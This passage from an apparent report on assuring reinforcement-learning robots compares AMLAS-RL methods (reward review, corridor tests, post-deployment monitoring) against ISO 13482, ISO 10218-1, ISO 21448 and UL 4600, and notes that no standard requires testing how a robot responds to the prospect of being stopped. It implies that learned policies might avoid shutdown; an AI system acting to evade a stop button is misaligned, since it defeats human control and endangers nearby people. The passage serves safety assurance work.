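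AMLAS-RL could bring together the warehouse robot's reward review, corridor test and search for odd behaviour after deployment. It would still depend on a safety requirement about people's access to the stop button. Imrie and colleagues' simulated vehicle had no people around it and no stop button, and they left trials on a physical robot to future work.

### What robot standards require

No robot standard appears to require any of these methods for a policy outside the safety functions. ISO 21448 applies to road vehicles, UL 4600 was written mainly for them, and the York methods are voluntary guidance. The tables of contents of ISO 10218-1 and the draft revision of ISO 13482 list no review of rewards or intervention data and no test of how a robot responds to the prospect of being stopped. The full texts of R15.08 and UL 3300 could require more than their scopes suggest.

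ISO 13482 accommodates these methods best, because its clause on incorrect autonomous decisions lets manufacturers choose their own measures but says they must show that the remaining risk is acceptable. A manufacturer could submit the reward function and the results of a corridor test as part of that evidence. For a warehouse robot, an assessor could ask for the same material under the general duty in ISO 12100 to identify hazards, but would have no clause to cite if the manufacturer said the stopping tests were enough.
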